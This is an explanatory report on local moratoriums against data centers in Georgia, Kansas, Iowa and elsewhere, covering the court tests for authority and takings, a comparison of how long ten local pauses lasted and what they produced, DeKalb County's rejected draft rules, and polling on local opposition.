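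## How long can a moratorium last before a court strikes it down?

The US Constitution sets no maximum length for a moratorium. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that a planning agency could stop construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months without automatically owing landowners compensation, but suggested that courts should look more closely at pauses longer than a year. A court can strike down a much shorter pause if the government lacks the power to adopt it. Supervisors in Imperial County, California, froze data center projects in June 2026, initially for about six weeks, and a court struck down the freeze in September.

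Developers can challenge a moratorium in two main ways. They can argue that the government had no authority to adopt it or skipped a step that state law requires. If they win, the moratorium is void. They can also argue that the moratorium is a *taking*, which means it deprives an owner of property, or of its use, to such an extent that the Constitution requires compensation. A government that loses a takings case owes money even if it had the authority to adopt the moratorium. The length of a moratorium matters mostly in takings cases.

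### Lawsuits over authority

Hill County, in rural north Texas, appears to have been the first in the state to adopt a data center moratorium, which was to last up to a year. A developer, RCM Hill, promptly sued for $100 million. According to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million acquiring rights to buy over 800 acres and seeking approvals for a 1,235-megawatt data center.

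The law firm K&L Gates described this as a takings-based claim in *Machines Fight Back* (2026), but the county's bigger problem was probably its lack of authority. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning power, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). In early June, weeks after adopting the moratorium, the county commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers. The company later dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

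No judge ruled on the Hill County moratorium. K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the quick repeal still seemed to support the argument that Texas counties cannot halt projects altogether, and that the new requirements might be onerous too. Shane Brassell, who heads the county government, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he considered the moratorium a success and believed the checklist was on firmer legal ground.

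Imperial County did have the power to adopt a moratorium, but it used an emergency procedure and could not show an emergency. Its supervisors had voted unanimously to freeze all data center projects through July (Suzuki, 2026, *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*). The developer of what would be California's largest data center sued, arguing that an emergency freeze requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that community opposition alone is not enough.

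The court found that the county had not provided enough evidence of such a threat, according to *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026). This test is hard for data center moratoriums to meet, because most of the harm that residents fear would come only after a data center is built. The county could still try again, and it began working on a new moratorium to address the court's concerns. The project also still needed an environmental review.

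The Logan County Board in Illinois adopted a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, but the local state's attorney then declared it invalid. According to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, the board was soon on track to consider applications for a $5 billion data center near the village of Latham, possibly as early as August.

### Suits by developers who say they had approval

Two other developers say local officials had already approved data centers on their land. ECO TIP West is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, over a 12-month moratorium that blocks its planned 750-megawatt project. The land is zoned for heavy industry, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). The company claims it spent more than $11 million relying on a county zoning permit confirming that the project was allowed by right. It also alleges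 the moratorium came out of "closed-door" discussions among county officials, WilmerHale reported.

Thor Equities, a New York developer, says that the city of Urbana, Ohio, worked with it for more than a year on a data center, annexed the site, rezoned it for manufacturing, and amended the zoning code in April 2025 to permit data centers. The company says it then invested more than $19.6 million, assembled about 230 acres, and submitted a site plan in February 2026, according to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* (2026). It alleges that the city improperly denied the application and adopted a 12-month moratorium after the public turned against the project. Thor sued the city, its council, and its zoning appeals board in federal court in June, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026).

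If these accounts are accurate, a shorter moratorium would not have helped either government much, because even a 30-day freeze might violate a vested right. Milton, Lawrence and Woodbury County are in a better position because they paused before anyone had applied. A developer in Georgia might still have a claim, though, if officials had given it assurances.

### Local power in Kansas and Iowa

Lawrence and Woodbury County already have zoning power, so they do not have Hill County's problem. Kansas and Iowa also give their cities and counties *home rule*, the power to act on local matters without the legislature's specific permission, as long as they do not conflict with state law. A temporary halt on zoning applications fits fairly well within those powers.

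Wabaunsee County, Kansas, west of Topeka, stopped accepting wind farm applications in late 2002, extended the pause several times, and banned commercial wind farms in 2004. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Zimmerman v. Board of County Commissioners* (2009). The landowners who sued challenged the ban, not the length of the pause, so the decision does not establish that a Kansas county may pause applications for well over a year. But the long pause did not prevent the county from defending the ban.

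Iowa's recent wind case doesn't settle how long a moratorium can last either. Worth County won even though it took about 14 months to replace its moratorium with new rules, but the dispute was mainly about those rules and the developer's vested rights.

Randy Larkin, Lawrence's deputy city attorney, told commissioners that moratoriums are "not favored in the law" and that the city had to "walk a fine line," the Lawrence Journal-World reported.

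A city can make its authority easier to defend by explaining it in the moratorium itself. The ordinance that Savannah, Georgia, drafted for an August hearing cites the city's home rule, zoning and planning powers. It also includes a statement that the city does not intend to regulate electric utilities, which is the state's job. That precaution could be useful because WilmerHale expects developers to argue in future cases that federal law overrides local restrictions, or that moratoriums violate equal protection or interfere with interstate commerce.

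State legislatures can also change local governments' powers. Georgia's Senate Bill 611, the proposed 90-day cap, was still in committee at its last recorded action. A new legislature takes office in January 2027, so a sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill.

Elsewhere, some legislators want their states to impose a pause. WilmerHale counted ten moratorium bills in six states. Both houses of New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order in July that paused some environmental permits for data centers above 50 megawatts.

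### First English: paying for a temporary taking

*Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, a digest of more than 100 cases, divides modern takings into four types. The two that matter most for moratoriums are total regulatory takings, in which a rule removes all economic use of land, and partial ones, in which it removes only some. (The others are physical takings, such as seizing land for a road, and exactions, in which a government demands something in return for a permit.)

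The Supreme Court decided whether a government owes compensation for a regulatory taking that it later ends in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a case about a church campground. The question had been unsettled for years.

The church owned 21 acres in a canyon in the Angeles National Forest, where it ran a retreat center and a recreation area for disabled children. A forest fire stripped the hills upstream in July 1977. The following February, a storm dropped 11 inches of rain, and the flood destroyed the church's buildings there. In January 1979, Los Angeles County adopted an interim ordinance that prohibited building or rebuilding in the flood area. The ordinance took effect immediately, and the church sued just over a month later, claiming it had lost all use of the property.

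California courts would not let the church seek damages for that period. Under state law at the time, an owner first had to get a court to declare the ordinance excessive, and the government had to pay only if it kept the ordinance in force after that. A county could therefore block all use of a property for years, lose in court, repeal the rule and pay nothing for those years.

The Supreme Court rejected this 6 to 3. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the period the taking was in effect. Repealing the regulation limits how much the government owes, but it must still pay for the time before the repeal.

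The decision is narrow because the justices assumed that the ordinance had deprived the church of all use of its property, which the lower courts had never decided. They also did not address "normal delays" in obtaining permits or changing zoning ordinances. According to Firestone's law review comment, *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra* (2003), the church won the right to seek compensation, but the courts eventually found that the restriction was not a taking, even though it had lasted more than six years.

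The Court said the government must pay for the value of the land's use during the taking, which is closer to rent than to the profits of an unbuilt project. By that measure, RCM Hill would have struggled to justify $100 million for a pause of a few weeks on land it had not yet bought.

### Tahoe-Sierra: 32 months without an automatic right to payment

*First English* left open whether it is a taking at all when a government deliberately stops construction for a limited time while it writes a plan. The Court took up that question in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

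Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, was losing its clarity because development increased the runoff into it. In 1980 the two states told their joint planning agency to write environmental standards and then a regional plan. The agency soon realized that it would miss its deadline, and stopped most construction on environmentally sensitive land in the meantime. The first moratorium lasted two years and the second eight months, for a total of 32 months.

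An association representing about 2,000 property owners sued, as did a group of about 400 people who owned vacant lots on sensitive land, many of whom had bought them to build a vacation or retirement home. The owners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule permanently removing all economically beneficial use of land is almost always a taking. The Tahoe owners argued that losing all use for 32 months was also a taking.

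The trial judge agreed, partly because the first moratorium had no fixed end date. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency, 6 to 3. Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *First English*, wrote the majority opinion.

The majority's central argument was that a landowner owns the land's future as well as its present use, so a court should not ask whether the 32 months of the ban had any value by themselves. The majority reasoned that the property would recover its value when the ban ended. The dissenters' reply has some force: an owner who wants to retire to a house on the lake may not be much comforted by the lot's value several years later.

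Stevens also had practical reasons for refusing to treat every temporary ban as a taking. If governments had to pay for every delay, ordinary planning would become very expensive, officials would hurry their decisions, and owners who expected new restrictions would rush to build before the plan was ready. An automatic rule would also produce odd results. An owner who lost all use of a lot for five days would have a guaranteed claim, while one who permanently lost 95% of a lot's value would have to argue the case on its facts.

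The majority also rejected a narrower rule, under which only delays of more than a year would automatically require compensation. Stevens accepted that a moratorium of more than a year perhaps "should be viewed with special skepticism," but he treated length as only one important factor. He thought even a one-year moratorium might impose no burden, because land values can keep rising while it is in force.

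This remark about one year is probably the closest thing to a national guideline, and it may help explain why so many local governments choose 12 months. But a court could still strike down a 12-month moratorium or uphold a longer one.

The justices also disagreed about how to count the time. A court order and a later plan had kept many owners from building after the 32 months ended, so Rehnquist counted nearly six years. He wrote that this bore "no resemblance to the short-term nature of traditional moratoria," as the California Planning & Development Report noted. The majority considered only the two moratoriums. A city that keeps extending a pause is safer assuming that a judge will count from the first day, whatever the council calls each extension.

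### What a judge would consider

Without an automatic rule, courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the owners of Grand Central Terminal could not build an office tower above the station. They weigh the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Firestone discusses how these considerations apply to a moratorium:

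- **Economic effect.** The owner needs evidence that the property lost value during the pause. The Tahoe owners had provided none for any individual lot.
- **Expectations.** Owners who buy land under strict zoning should expect further regulation. The Tahoe area already had heavy restrictions before the moratoriums.
- **Purpose.** A pause that protects a planning process from a rush of construction is easier to justify, especially if it applies to many owners. Each owner gives up something but is also protected from what the neighbors might build.
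- **Good faith and progress.** The Tahoe agency missed its deadlines, but the trial judge found that it had worked honestly and reasonably toward a plan.
- **Length.** A longer pause needs a better explanation.

A data center moratorium is much easier to defend in court than the one at Lake Tahoe, which kept many owners from building anything. In Lawrence, a company with an industrial lot can still build a warehouse or a factory during the pause. The Savannah ordinance likewise states that owners keep all economically viable uses of their land. A developer would therefore find it very hard to prove a total taking and would have to argue that losing one profitable use for a limited time was unfair.

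That could still be a serious loss. Land with access to a large supply of electricity may be worth far more to a data center company than to a warehouse company, and a pause could make a developer lose its customer or its place in line for power. But a developer must first show that it owned something the government could take. In 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the developer could try again.

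This problem could affect many data center projects, because companies often collect options and contracts before they buy land, as MidAmerican's affiliate did at Salix. The farmers who granted the options still own their fields and can farm them, so they would have trouble proving much of a loss from a temporary moratorium.

### Asking for an exception before suing

An owner usually cannot bring a takings claim over a particular property until the government has made a final decision about it, because a judge cannot tell how much use the owner has lost if the city might still allow the project or a smaller version of it. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Court described this as requiring owners to take the reasonable and necessary steps that let officials use their full discretion.

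The Supreme Court once also required owners to seek compensation through state procedures before going to federal court. It dropped that requirement in 2019, in *Knick v. Township of Scott*. Owners can now go to federal court sooner, but they still need the final decision.

An exception clause adds a step before that decision. If a developer in Lawrence says the moratorium has ruined its investment, the city can answer that the developer should have asked for an exception first. Mayor Finkeldei framed this argument in July as one about standing, but lawyers usually treat it as a question of *ripeness*, or whether a dispute is ready for a judge.

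The clause does not protect the city from every lawsuit. A developer could still argue that the city had no authority to adopt the moratorium, since no decision about an individual property would settle that question. The developer could also claim that the moratorium was a taking for everyone from the day it passed, but the owners at Lake Tahoe lost on that argument. Stevens suggested that some of them might have won if they had challenged the effect on their own lots instead.

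Exceptions can also make a moratorium fairer if they help the owners it hurts most. Savannah's draft has a hardship test of this kind. An owner must prove, among other things, that the property would otherwise lose all economically viable use. But the owner must also commit enough money to offset the project's full effect on water, sewers, roads and electricity. Someone with a very good takings claim might be unable to afford that, and the city would then be refusing the owner most likely to win in court.

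Lawrence's commissioners will instead consider whether a project is consistent with the purpose of the coming rules, a test that does not mention hardship to the owner. That test would help a developer with a quiet, efficient project, but perhaps not an owner who was losing money. Adding a hardship test would give the city a better defense if such an owner sued.

### Seven months, 12 months and 24 months

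Milton's moratorium is the easiest to defend on length. If it runs to January 16, 2027, it will have lasted 215 days, which is also the maximum in Savannah's draft. Georgia's highest court has already accepted reasonable temporary pauses in principle, and Milton held a hearing before adopting the long extension.

Another extension would be harder to justify unless the city could show progress from the first seven months. By early December, Milton had not announced any draft rules. Savannah's draft would allow only one extension, of up to 60 days, and only if the council formally found that its study was unfinished and the pause still necessary. Milton could voluntarily make similar findings, which would give a judge a reason for the delay and require the council to check whether staff needed more time.

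Woodbury County's moratorium lasts 12 months, and the Supreme Court has suggested special skepticism only for moratoriums longer than a year. The county also has good evidence of progress, since its staff outlined possible rules within about two months and its zoning commission has discussed the subject in several towns. A takings claim against the original moratorium would probably fail.

If the supervisors extended the moratorium, they would need to explain why a year had not been enough. A few more months to finish hearings on a written draft would be much easier to defend than another full year. The lawsuit over the Salix annexation would be a poor reason for an extension, because the county can write rules for the rest of its land without knowing who controls that site.

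Lawrence's 24-month moratorium needs the most justification. It is twice as long as the period Stevens mentioned, though eight months shorter than the pause at Lake Tahoe. But the Tahoe planners were writing environmental standards and a development plan for an entire region, while Lawrence is writing rules for one kind of building in one city.

Lawrence still has a reasonable case. Its planning director said the work might take 24 months, the moratorium has a fixed end date, and owners can ask for exceptions and put their land to other uses in the meantime. Firestone cites a 1992 case against the city of Woodbury, Minnesota (unrelated to Woodbury County, Iowa), in which a state appeals court ruled that a two-year building moratorium was not automatically a taking. That decision does not bind Kansas courts, but it involved a moratorium of the same length as Lawrence's.

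Lawrence's moratorium could become harder to defend in its second year. Jeff Crick, the planning director, also thought that 12 months was possible. If staff finished by the summer of 2027 and the commission left the moratorium in place, a developer could reasonably ask why it was still needed. The special use permit requirement that the city adopted in October 2026 would help the developer's argument, because the commission can now refuse an unsuitable data center without a moratorium. The city could answer that it still had no written limits on noise or water use for judging applications, but only if it was still working on them.

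The commission can avoid most of this risk by publishing its progress and ending the moratorium when the new rules take effect. If it waits and a court finds a taking, repealing the moratorium would not cancel the compensation the city owes for the months it was in force.

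## What have other data center pauses produced, and how long did they last?

Local governments have usually extended their data center pauses when the first period ran out, and few have finished writing rules in that time. Five of ten cities and counties in Georgia, Kansas, Iowa and Kentucky have extended their pauses. Leavenworth County, Kansas, let its 90-day pause lapse (Linenberger, 2026, *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote*). None of the ten has reported adopting a complete set of data center rules during its pause. DeKalb County, Georgia, came closest, with four drafts in a year, but its commissioners voted down the last one.

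### Ten pauses compared

Like Milton, Cherokee County started with a one-month pause, which its commissioners adopted in July and extended by 180 days in August, WSB-TV (2026) reported. Roswell adopted a 90-day emergency pause on data centers in January, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026). That was about three times as long as the city's earlier billboard freeze, which led to the 2001 ruling on short moratoriums.

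In the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026), staff proposed a 155-day pause with an option to extend. The council approved it in late August, according to Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026). Two weeks later, the surrounding Chatham County moved to impose a pause of the same length on its unincorporated land. (The Chatham County that a developer is suing is in North Carolina.) Matching pauses leave a developer less to gain from annexation, though smaller cities in the county, such as Pooler and Garden City, would need their own.

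Linn County, Iowa, adopted an initial 18-month pause in July by a 2–1 vote, even though it already had a detailed data center ordinance. Supervisor Sami Scheetz voted no because he thought the pause would push developers toward small towns with weaker rules, according to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026). Times Republican's *Supervisors OK six-month data center moratorium resolution* (2026) reported that Marshall County, also in Iowa, adopted a six-month pause in September. Lexington, Kentucky, adopted its pause on June 9 and extended it in October by about a year, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026).

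DeKalb County, on the east side of Atlanta, has extended its pause most often. Its commissioners voted 4–3 on July 8, 2025, to adopt a 100-day pause, according to Bisnow's *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*. They extended it that October, as WABE's *Tensions flare at DeKalb zoning meeting about data centers* noted, then again in December and in June 2026. The end date has since moved to March 30, 2027, the news site Capital B reported.

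Commissioner Ted Terry had proposed a longer extension of 12 months in December 2025 to allow time for an independent environmental and public health study, but lost by one vote, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2025). His pause would have ended in December 2026, more than three months before the current end date. In June the commission also rejected a nine-month extension. WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the county attorney advised commissioners to listen to staff about how much time they needed, and that the commissioners settled on 100 days.

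| Place | First pause | Extensions | Current end date | Result so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee County, Georgia | 30 days from July 21, 2026 | 180 days | Mid-February 2027 | No ordinance and no applications as of August | WSB-TV |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days from July 8, 2025 | Four | March 30, 2027 | Commissioners rejected the draft rules; a landowner is suing | Bisnow; Capital B |
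| Roswell, Georgia | 90 days from January 2026 | None reported | April 12, 2026 | No new rules reported | FOX 5 Atlanta |
| Marietta, Georgia | About six months from July 8, 2026 | One year | December 31, 2027 | Approved one exempt project; dropped a plan for permanent limits | 95.5 WSB |
| Cobb County, Georgia | About six months from February 2026 | Six months | February 24, 2027 | Rules in preparation, with no timetable as of August | East Cobb News |
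| Savannah, Georgia | 155 days from late August 2026 | None yet | Late January 2027 | Staff study under way | City of Savannah; Direct Message News |
| Leavenworth County, Kansas | 90 days from May 2026 | Rejected, 3–2 | Lapsed in August 2026 | Cleared the way for a large project | Linenberger |
| Linn County, Iowa | 18 months from July 2026 | None yet | Early 2028 | Replacement rules under study | Direct Message News |
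| Marshall County, Iowa | Six months from September 23, 2026 | None yet | March 2027 | No new rules reported | Times Republican |
| Lexington, Kentucky | From June 9, 2026 | One | October 31, 2027 | Advanced limits on where data centers can go | City of Lexington |

Half of the ten places have extended their pauses, but this understates how common extensions are because the first pauses in Savannah, Linn County and Marshall County have not run out yet. Of the other seven places, five extended, Leavenworth County refused to, and Roswell reported no extension. The median first pause was about five months among the nine places that stated a length. If all ten pauses run to their current end dates, their median total length will be between nine and ten months.

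These places are not a random sample. Six are in Georgia, where case law favors a short first pause, so an extension there is often planned rather than a sign that the work has gone badly. Reporters also tend to cover pauses that draw crowds and may miss a county that quietly finishes its rules. A count of every American moratorium might give a quite different share.

### Leavenworth County lets its pause lapse

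Leavenworth County's commissioners voted on August 5 against extending their 90-day data center pause, which was due to end that week. Mike Stieben had proposed an extension through January 31, and Mike Smith supported it. They wanted to wait because three new members would join the five-member board in January. Vanessa Reid, Willie Dove and Jeff Culbertson voted no, and the pause expired.

Three of the five, including Culbertson, were about to leave office, so the outgoing members were divided too. The extension would have given the new board only about two weeks before the pause expired again, but that was enough time to vote on another one.

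Linenberger said the vote paved the way for a massive data center south of Tonganoxie. Cloverleaf Infrastructure wants to build near the town. The new commissioners may still be able to change the rules for the data center. Kansas generally protects a project from new rules only once substantial work is done, and a large project could hardly get that far between August and January unless it already had most of its approvals.

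### Megawatts or square feet

Data center rules need to distinguish the buildings that residents are protesting from ordinary server rooms. Savannah did this by electrical capacity, pausing data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Its pause also bars owners from converting warehouses and industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more. Durham County, North Carolina, used floor area and adopted a nine-month pause in August on data centers and expansions beyond 100,000 square feet, according to Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*.

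Floor area is easier to check because a planner can read it off a site plan, but it is a poor guide to how much power a building uses. In DeKalb County's *Application of the Director of Planning and Sustainability to amend Chapter 27* (2026), planners estimated that an 80,000-square-foot data center could demand 12 megawatts. Savannah's threshold would cover that building, but Durham's would not. A developer could avoid a power threshold by splitting a project into nine-megawatt phases, unless the rule counts the whole site at its final size.

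DeKalb's planners tried both measures. Their first draft, DeKalb County (2025), classified data centers partly by electrical load, but gave the load in megawatt-hours, which measure energy, not the rate of use. By January 2026 the classes depended on floor area and on whether the site had a substation, which converts high-voltage power to a lower voltage.

Lexington's council focused on location instead. In October it advanced an amendment to remove "computer and data processing centers" as a principal use in several zones, and it asked the city's Planning Commission to consider a special data center zone. Lexington prohibits any use that a zone does not list, so the amendment would effectively ban data centers in those zones. Officials in Cobb and DeKalb counties, by contrast, treated unlisted data centers as similar to uses the code already allowed.

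### What DeKalb's draft would have required

DeKalb had only two data centers when its planners wrote the January draft, one of 3,350 square feet and one of 88,000. The draft covered projects many times larger and set stricter rules as size increased. The table compares the January requirements for industrial districts with the final version in June.

| Class | Floor area | January 2026 | June 2026 |
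|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 20,000 square feet | By right | By right |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 | By right | Special permit |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999, with a substation | Special permit, except on some former industrial sites | Special permit |
| Campus | 500,000 or more | Special permit, except on some former industrial sites | Special permit, with a cap of 1 million square feet |

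*Source: DeKalb County for January; DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* for June.*

The January draft also allowed accessory data centers of less than 2,000 square feet in office districts, and it allowed small and medium data centers there with a special permit. It counted outdoor equipment as floor area, so a developer could not qualify for a smaller class by putting electrical equipment outside. But a 150,000-square-foot building without a substation would have been too large for the medium class and would not have met the definition of a major data center.

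The exception for former industrial sites was probably the biggest gap. A company could have built even a campus without a special permit if the site had industrial buildings before the end of 2024, no active business license in the past six months, and no homes within 500 feet (unless a major road ran between them). The new buildings could not expand the footprint by more than 25%. This would have steered developers toward empty warehouses and away from woodland, but elected officials would not have voted on these projects, so neighbors would have had no vote to influence. The June draft removed the exception, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

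In industrial districts, the January version required data centers to be at least 500 feet from residential and mixed-use land and from county parks and trails. The minimum distance from homes was 300 feet where a highway or major road ran along the boundary. The commissioners could reduce any of these distances when granting a special permit. The two largest classes also had to be at least half a mile from major transit stops, where the county wanted development that attracts pedestrians.

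DeKalb's draft would have limited noise at the property line to 65 decibels during the day and 55 at night. Commissioner Nick Newkirk of Bulloch County, in southeast Georgia, brought a loudspeaker to a September meeting and measured a 60-decibel noise from the back of the room. He had recorded similar levels near the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, according to the Statesboro Herald's *County commission, by 4-3 vote with chair’s tiebreaker, kills proposal* (2026). DeKalb's draft would have allowed that level during the day but not at night.

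Planners later added C-weighted sound measurements to the usual A-weighted ones. A-weighting discounts low frequencies, so an A-weighted reading can be low even when a deep hum is keeping people awake.

Backup generators had to meet the strictest federal emission tier for diesel engines and could not run for more than 72 hours in a row. Operators could test them for up to 10 hours a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

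The January draft required closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, and prohibited evaporative systems. Staff cited estimates that a hyperscale data center uses 550,000 gallons of water a day and that closed loops can cut water use by 70%, though they typically need more electricity. The draft did not cap the amount of water a data center could use, but it required applicants to submit a plan showing that they would not significantly strain the county's water supply, which comes from a single source.

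The power rules were similar. Before getting a permit to clear land, a developer had to show that the utility had agreed to serve the site. The developer also had to offset at least 10% of its power use with renewable or other sustainable sources. A developer that offset 45% could build to 150 feet, twice the normal height limit. The draft did not cap the number of megawatts.

The draft was therefore fairly specific about distance, noise and generators, which a county inspector can check. It mostly required studies of water and power use, and left the commissioners to decide whether a project would use too much.

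### A unanimous no

DeKalb's Planning Commission recommended approving the drafts in November 2025, with one abstention, but only one of five community councils did so that autumn. AJC (2025) reported that some residents objected to regulating large data centers instead of banning them.

On June 23, 2026, at least a dozen residents spoke against the fourth draft, and nobody spoke for it. Gina Mangham, an opponent of data centers, complained that the county was asking for comments on a text it had published less than a week earlier. "We do not want data centers in DeKalb County, period," she said, according to *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers* (Williams, 2026).

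Commissioner LaDena Bolton supported amending the code. "In order to say no to a data center, we have to define them," she said. Terry wanted more study of the heat that large data centers release into nearby neighborhoods and moved to delay the decision for months. The commissioners voted 5–2 to defer it until August 11.

Late that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick reopened the question, and the commission reversed itself and unanimously rejected the draft. Davis Johnson said that she and the public wanted it denied, while Patrick gave no reason.

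Accounts differed on what the commissioners had turned down. Williams and WABE reported that the June draft increased the minimum distance between data centers and homes to 750 feet. The county's summary applied the 750 feet to parks and trails and still listed 500 feet for homes. WABE also put the threshold for a special permit at 100,000 square feet, while Williams and the county put it at 20,000. Given these differences, residents' complaint that they had only a few days to read the draft seems fair.

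Bolton was still right about the law. County planners had already told a developer in writing that, without specific rules for data centers, they would treat one as a kind of communications utility. The code allows those by right on light industrial land. The moratorium blocks such a project for now, but if it expires or a court strikes it down, the county will be left with much weaker rules than the ones the residents opposed.

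### The film studio that became a data center plan

The developer with those letters is Shadowbox Studios, which bought 155 acres of light industrial land in south DeKalb in 2021 to build a film studio. Its lawyers say in DeKalb County's *Zoning Board of Appeals (ZBA) Application* (2026) that planners confirmed in June 2023, April 2024 and February 2025 that the company could build a data center there by right. They also say Shadowbox asked Georgia Power for 651 megawatts, canceled the studio in July 2024, and has spent about $36.7 million on the data center since then.

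On July 3, 2025, county staff agreed to meet Shadowbox two weeks later, before the company filed an application. The commissioners adopted the moratorium on July 8. Shadowbox says the staff chose the meeting date to mislead it. The company filed anyway in March 2026, and the county refused to process the application.

Shadowbox claims a vested right based on official assurances. Howard Carson lost on a similar claim in Forsyth County because an official had only told him what was already in the code. Shadowbox's lawyers argue that DeKalb's code didn't mention data centers, so the company had to ask the planners, who gave an answer that wasn't in the code.

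Three letters are stronger evidence than one conversation, but a court could still read them as opinions about zoning, not assurances that a permit would follow. Shadowbox might also have locked in the existing rules by filing an application in the two years between the first letter and the moratorium. County staff said the letters had created no vested right and recommended that the appeals board reject the claim as premature (DeKalb County, 2026).

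Capital B reported that Shadowbox and an affiliated real estate company have since sued over the moratorium. WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026) appears to describe the same dispute.

The rejected draft might have stopped the project at its planned size. The June cap was one million square feet, and 95.5 WSB's *Plans for massive metro Atlanta data center hit another roadblock* (2026) put the project at more than that. If the courts find that Shadowbox has no vested right, the county will still need a similar rule before its pause ends.

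The June vote may also have made the pause harder to defend. By March 2027 it will have lasted almost 21 months, and Shadowbox is already citing the Supreme Court's remark that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve special skepticism. The county can point to four drafts as evidence of honest work, but it would have more trouble explaining what the extra months are for, since the commissioners rejected the result without saying what they wanted instead.

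### Marietta nearly lifts its pause

Marietta's council was due to vote on November 12 on ending its moratorium early. The proposal would have limited data centers to heavily industrial areas and required a special permit for each one, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026). Mayor Steve Tumlin said the local utility's limit was 20 megawatts. "We just want to define it, so we can move on," he said.

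After hearing from residents, the council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium through 2027. Several residents thanked the members but criticized how they had handled the discussions, and one council member called it a matter of public trust, 95.5 WSB reported.

As in DeKalb, the public preferred a pause to the rules that were supposed to follow it. That was understandable because lifting the pause would have let developers apply again. But Lexington's council did both in October, extending its moratorium and advancing permanent limits, so it can keep working on the harder questions while part of the new code is under way.

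Bulloch County's commissioners have agreed more easily on a temporary pause than on a permanent ban. In September they voted 4–3 against an amendment to ban data centers permanently, with the chairman casting the deciding vote. On December 1 they voted 3–0 to extend the temporary moratorium for six months, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026). Only three commissioners were present to vote, so the 3–0 vote may overstate how much the commissioners agree.

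### Pauses that ended with rules

Nashville's six-month pause on permit applications ended on December 1, 2026, with new data center regulations in place, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

The first dispute over the new rules came that week. DC Blox wanted to build a data center beside the Nashville Zoo, within yards of some of its 3,700 animals, according to Schiavo's *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). The city's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that the company had no vested right to build under the old rules and would have to meet the new ones, The Nashville Focal reported in *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). DC Blox can appeal in court. If the ruling stands, Nashville's pause will have done what its supporters wanted, though the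 new rules might still allow a data center on that site.

Hall County, northeast of Atlanta, approved rules in September on where data centers can go and what developers must do to get approval, according to the Gainesville Times' *Hall County approves data center rules and zoning updates* (2026).

Athens-Clarke County, Georgia, wrote its rules in stages. On April 7, its commissioners adopted a first set of text amendments and immediately asked the Planning Commission to draft more, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The requested additions included energy and water plans, limits on size and clustering, community benefits, and a plan for closing the site. DeKalb's commissioners could have done the same in June by adopting only the definitions and the special permit requirement and sending the disputed distances back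 to staff.

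## What do towns gain and lose by pausing?

A pause gives a town time to set limits on water, noise and location before it has to judge a real project. It does almost nothing about electric bills, because cities in Kansas, like most cities elsewhere, don't set electric rates. The town mainly risks losing property tax revenue, and only if a developer would otherwise have come.

### What residents object to

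Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 American adults between March 2 and 18, 2026. Interviewers asked whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. The margin of error was four points. In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

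Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that opposition to building local data centers was highest in the Midwest (76%) and the South (75%), the regions that include Kansas, Iowa and Georgia. Two later polls reported by TechRadar (2026) found 69% and 75% opposed, so Gallup's March result was not an outlier. But Gallup did not ask about moratoriums, and someone could oppose a nearby data center while thinking the town's ordinary permit process was enough to stop it.

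In April, Gallup asked a separate online panel for its reasons. Among opponents, 18% mentioned water, 18% energy, and 16% pollution, including noise. About one in five were concerned about local quality of life, including other possible uses for the land, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills.

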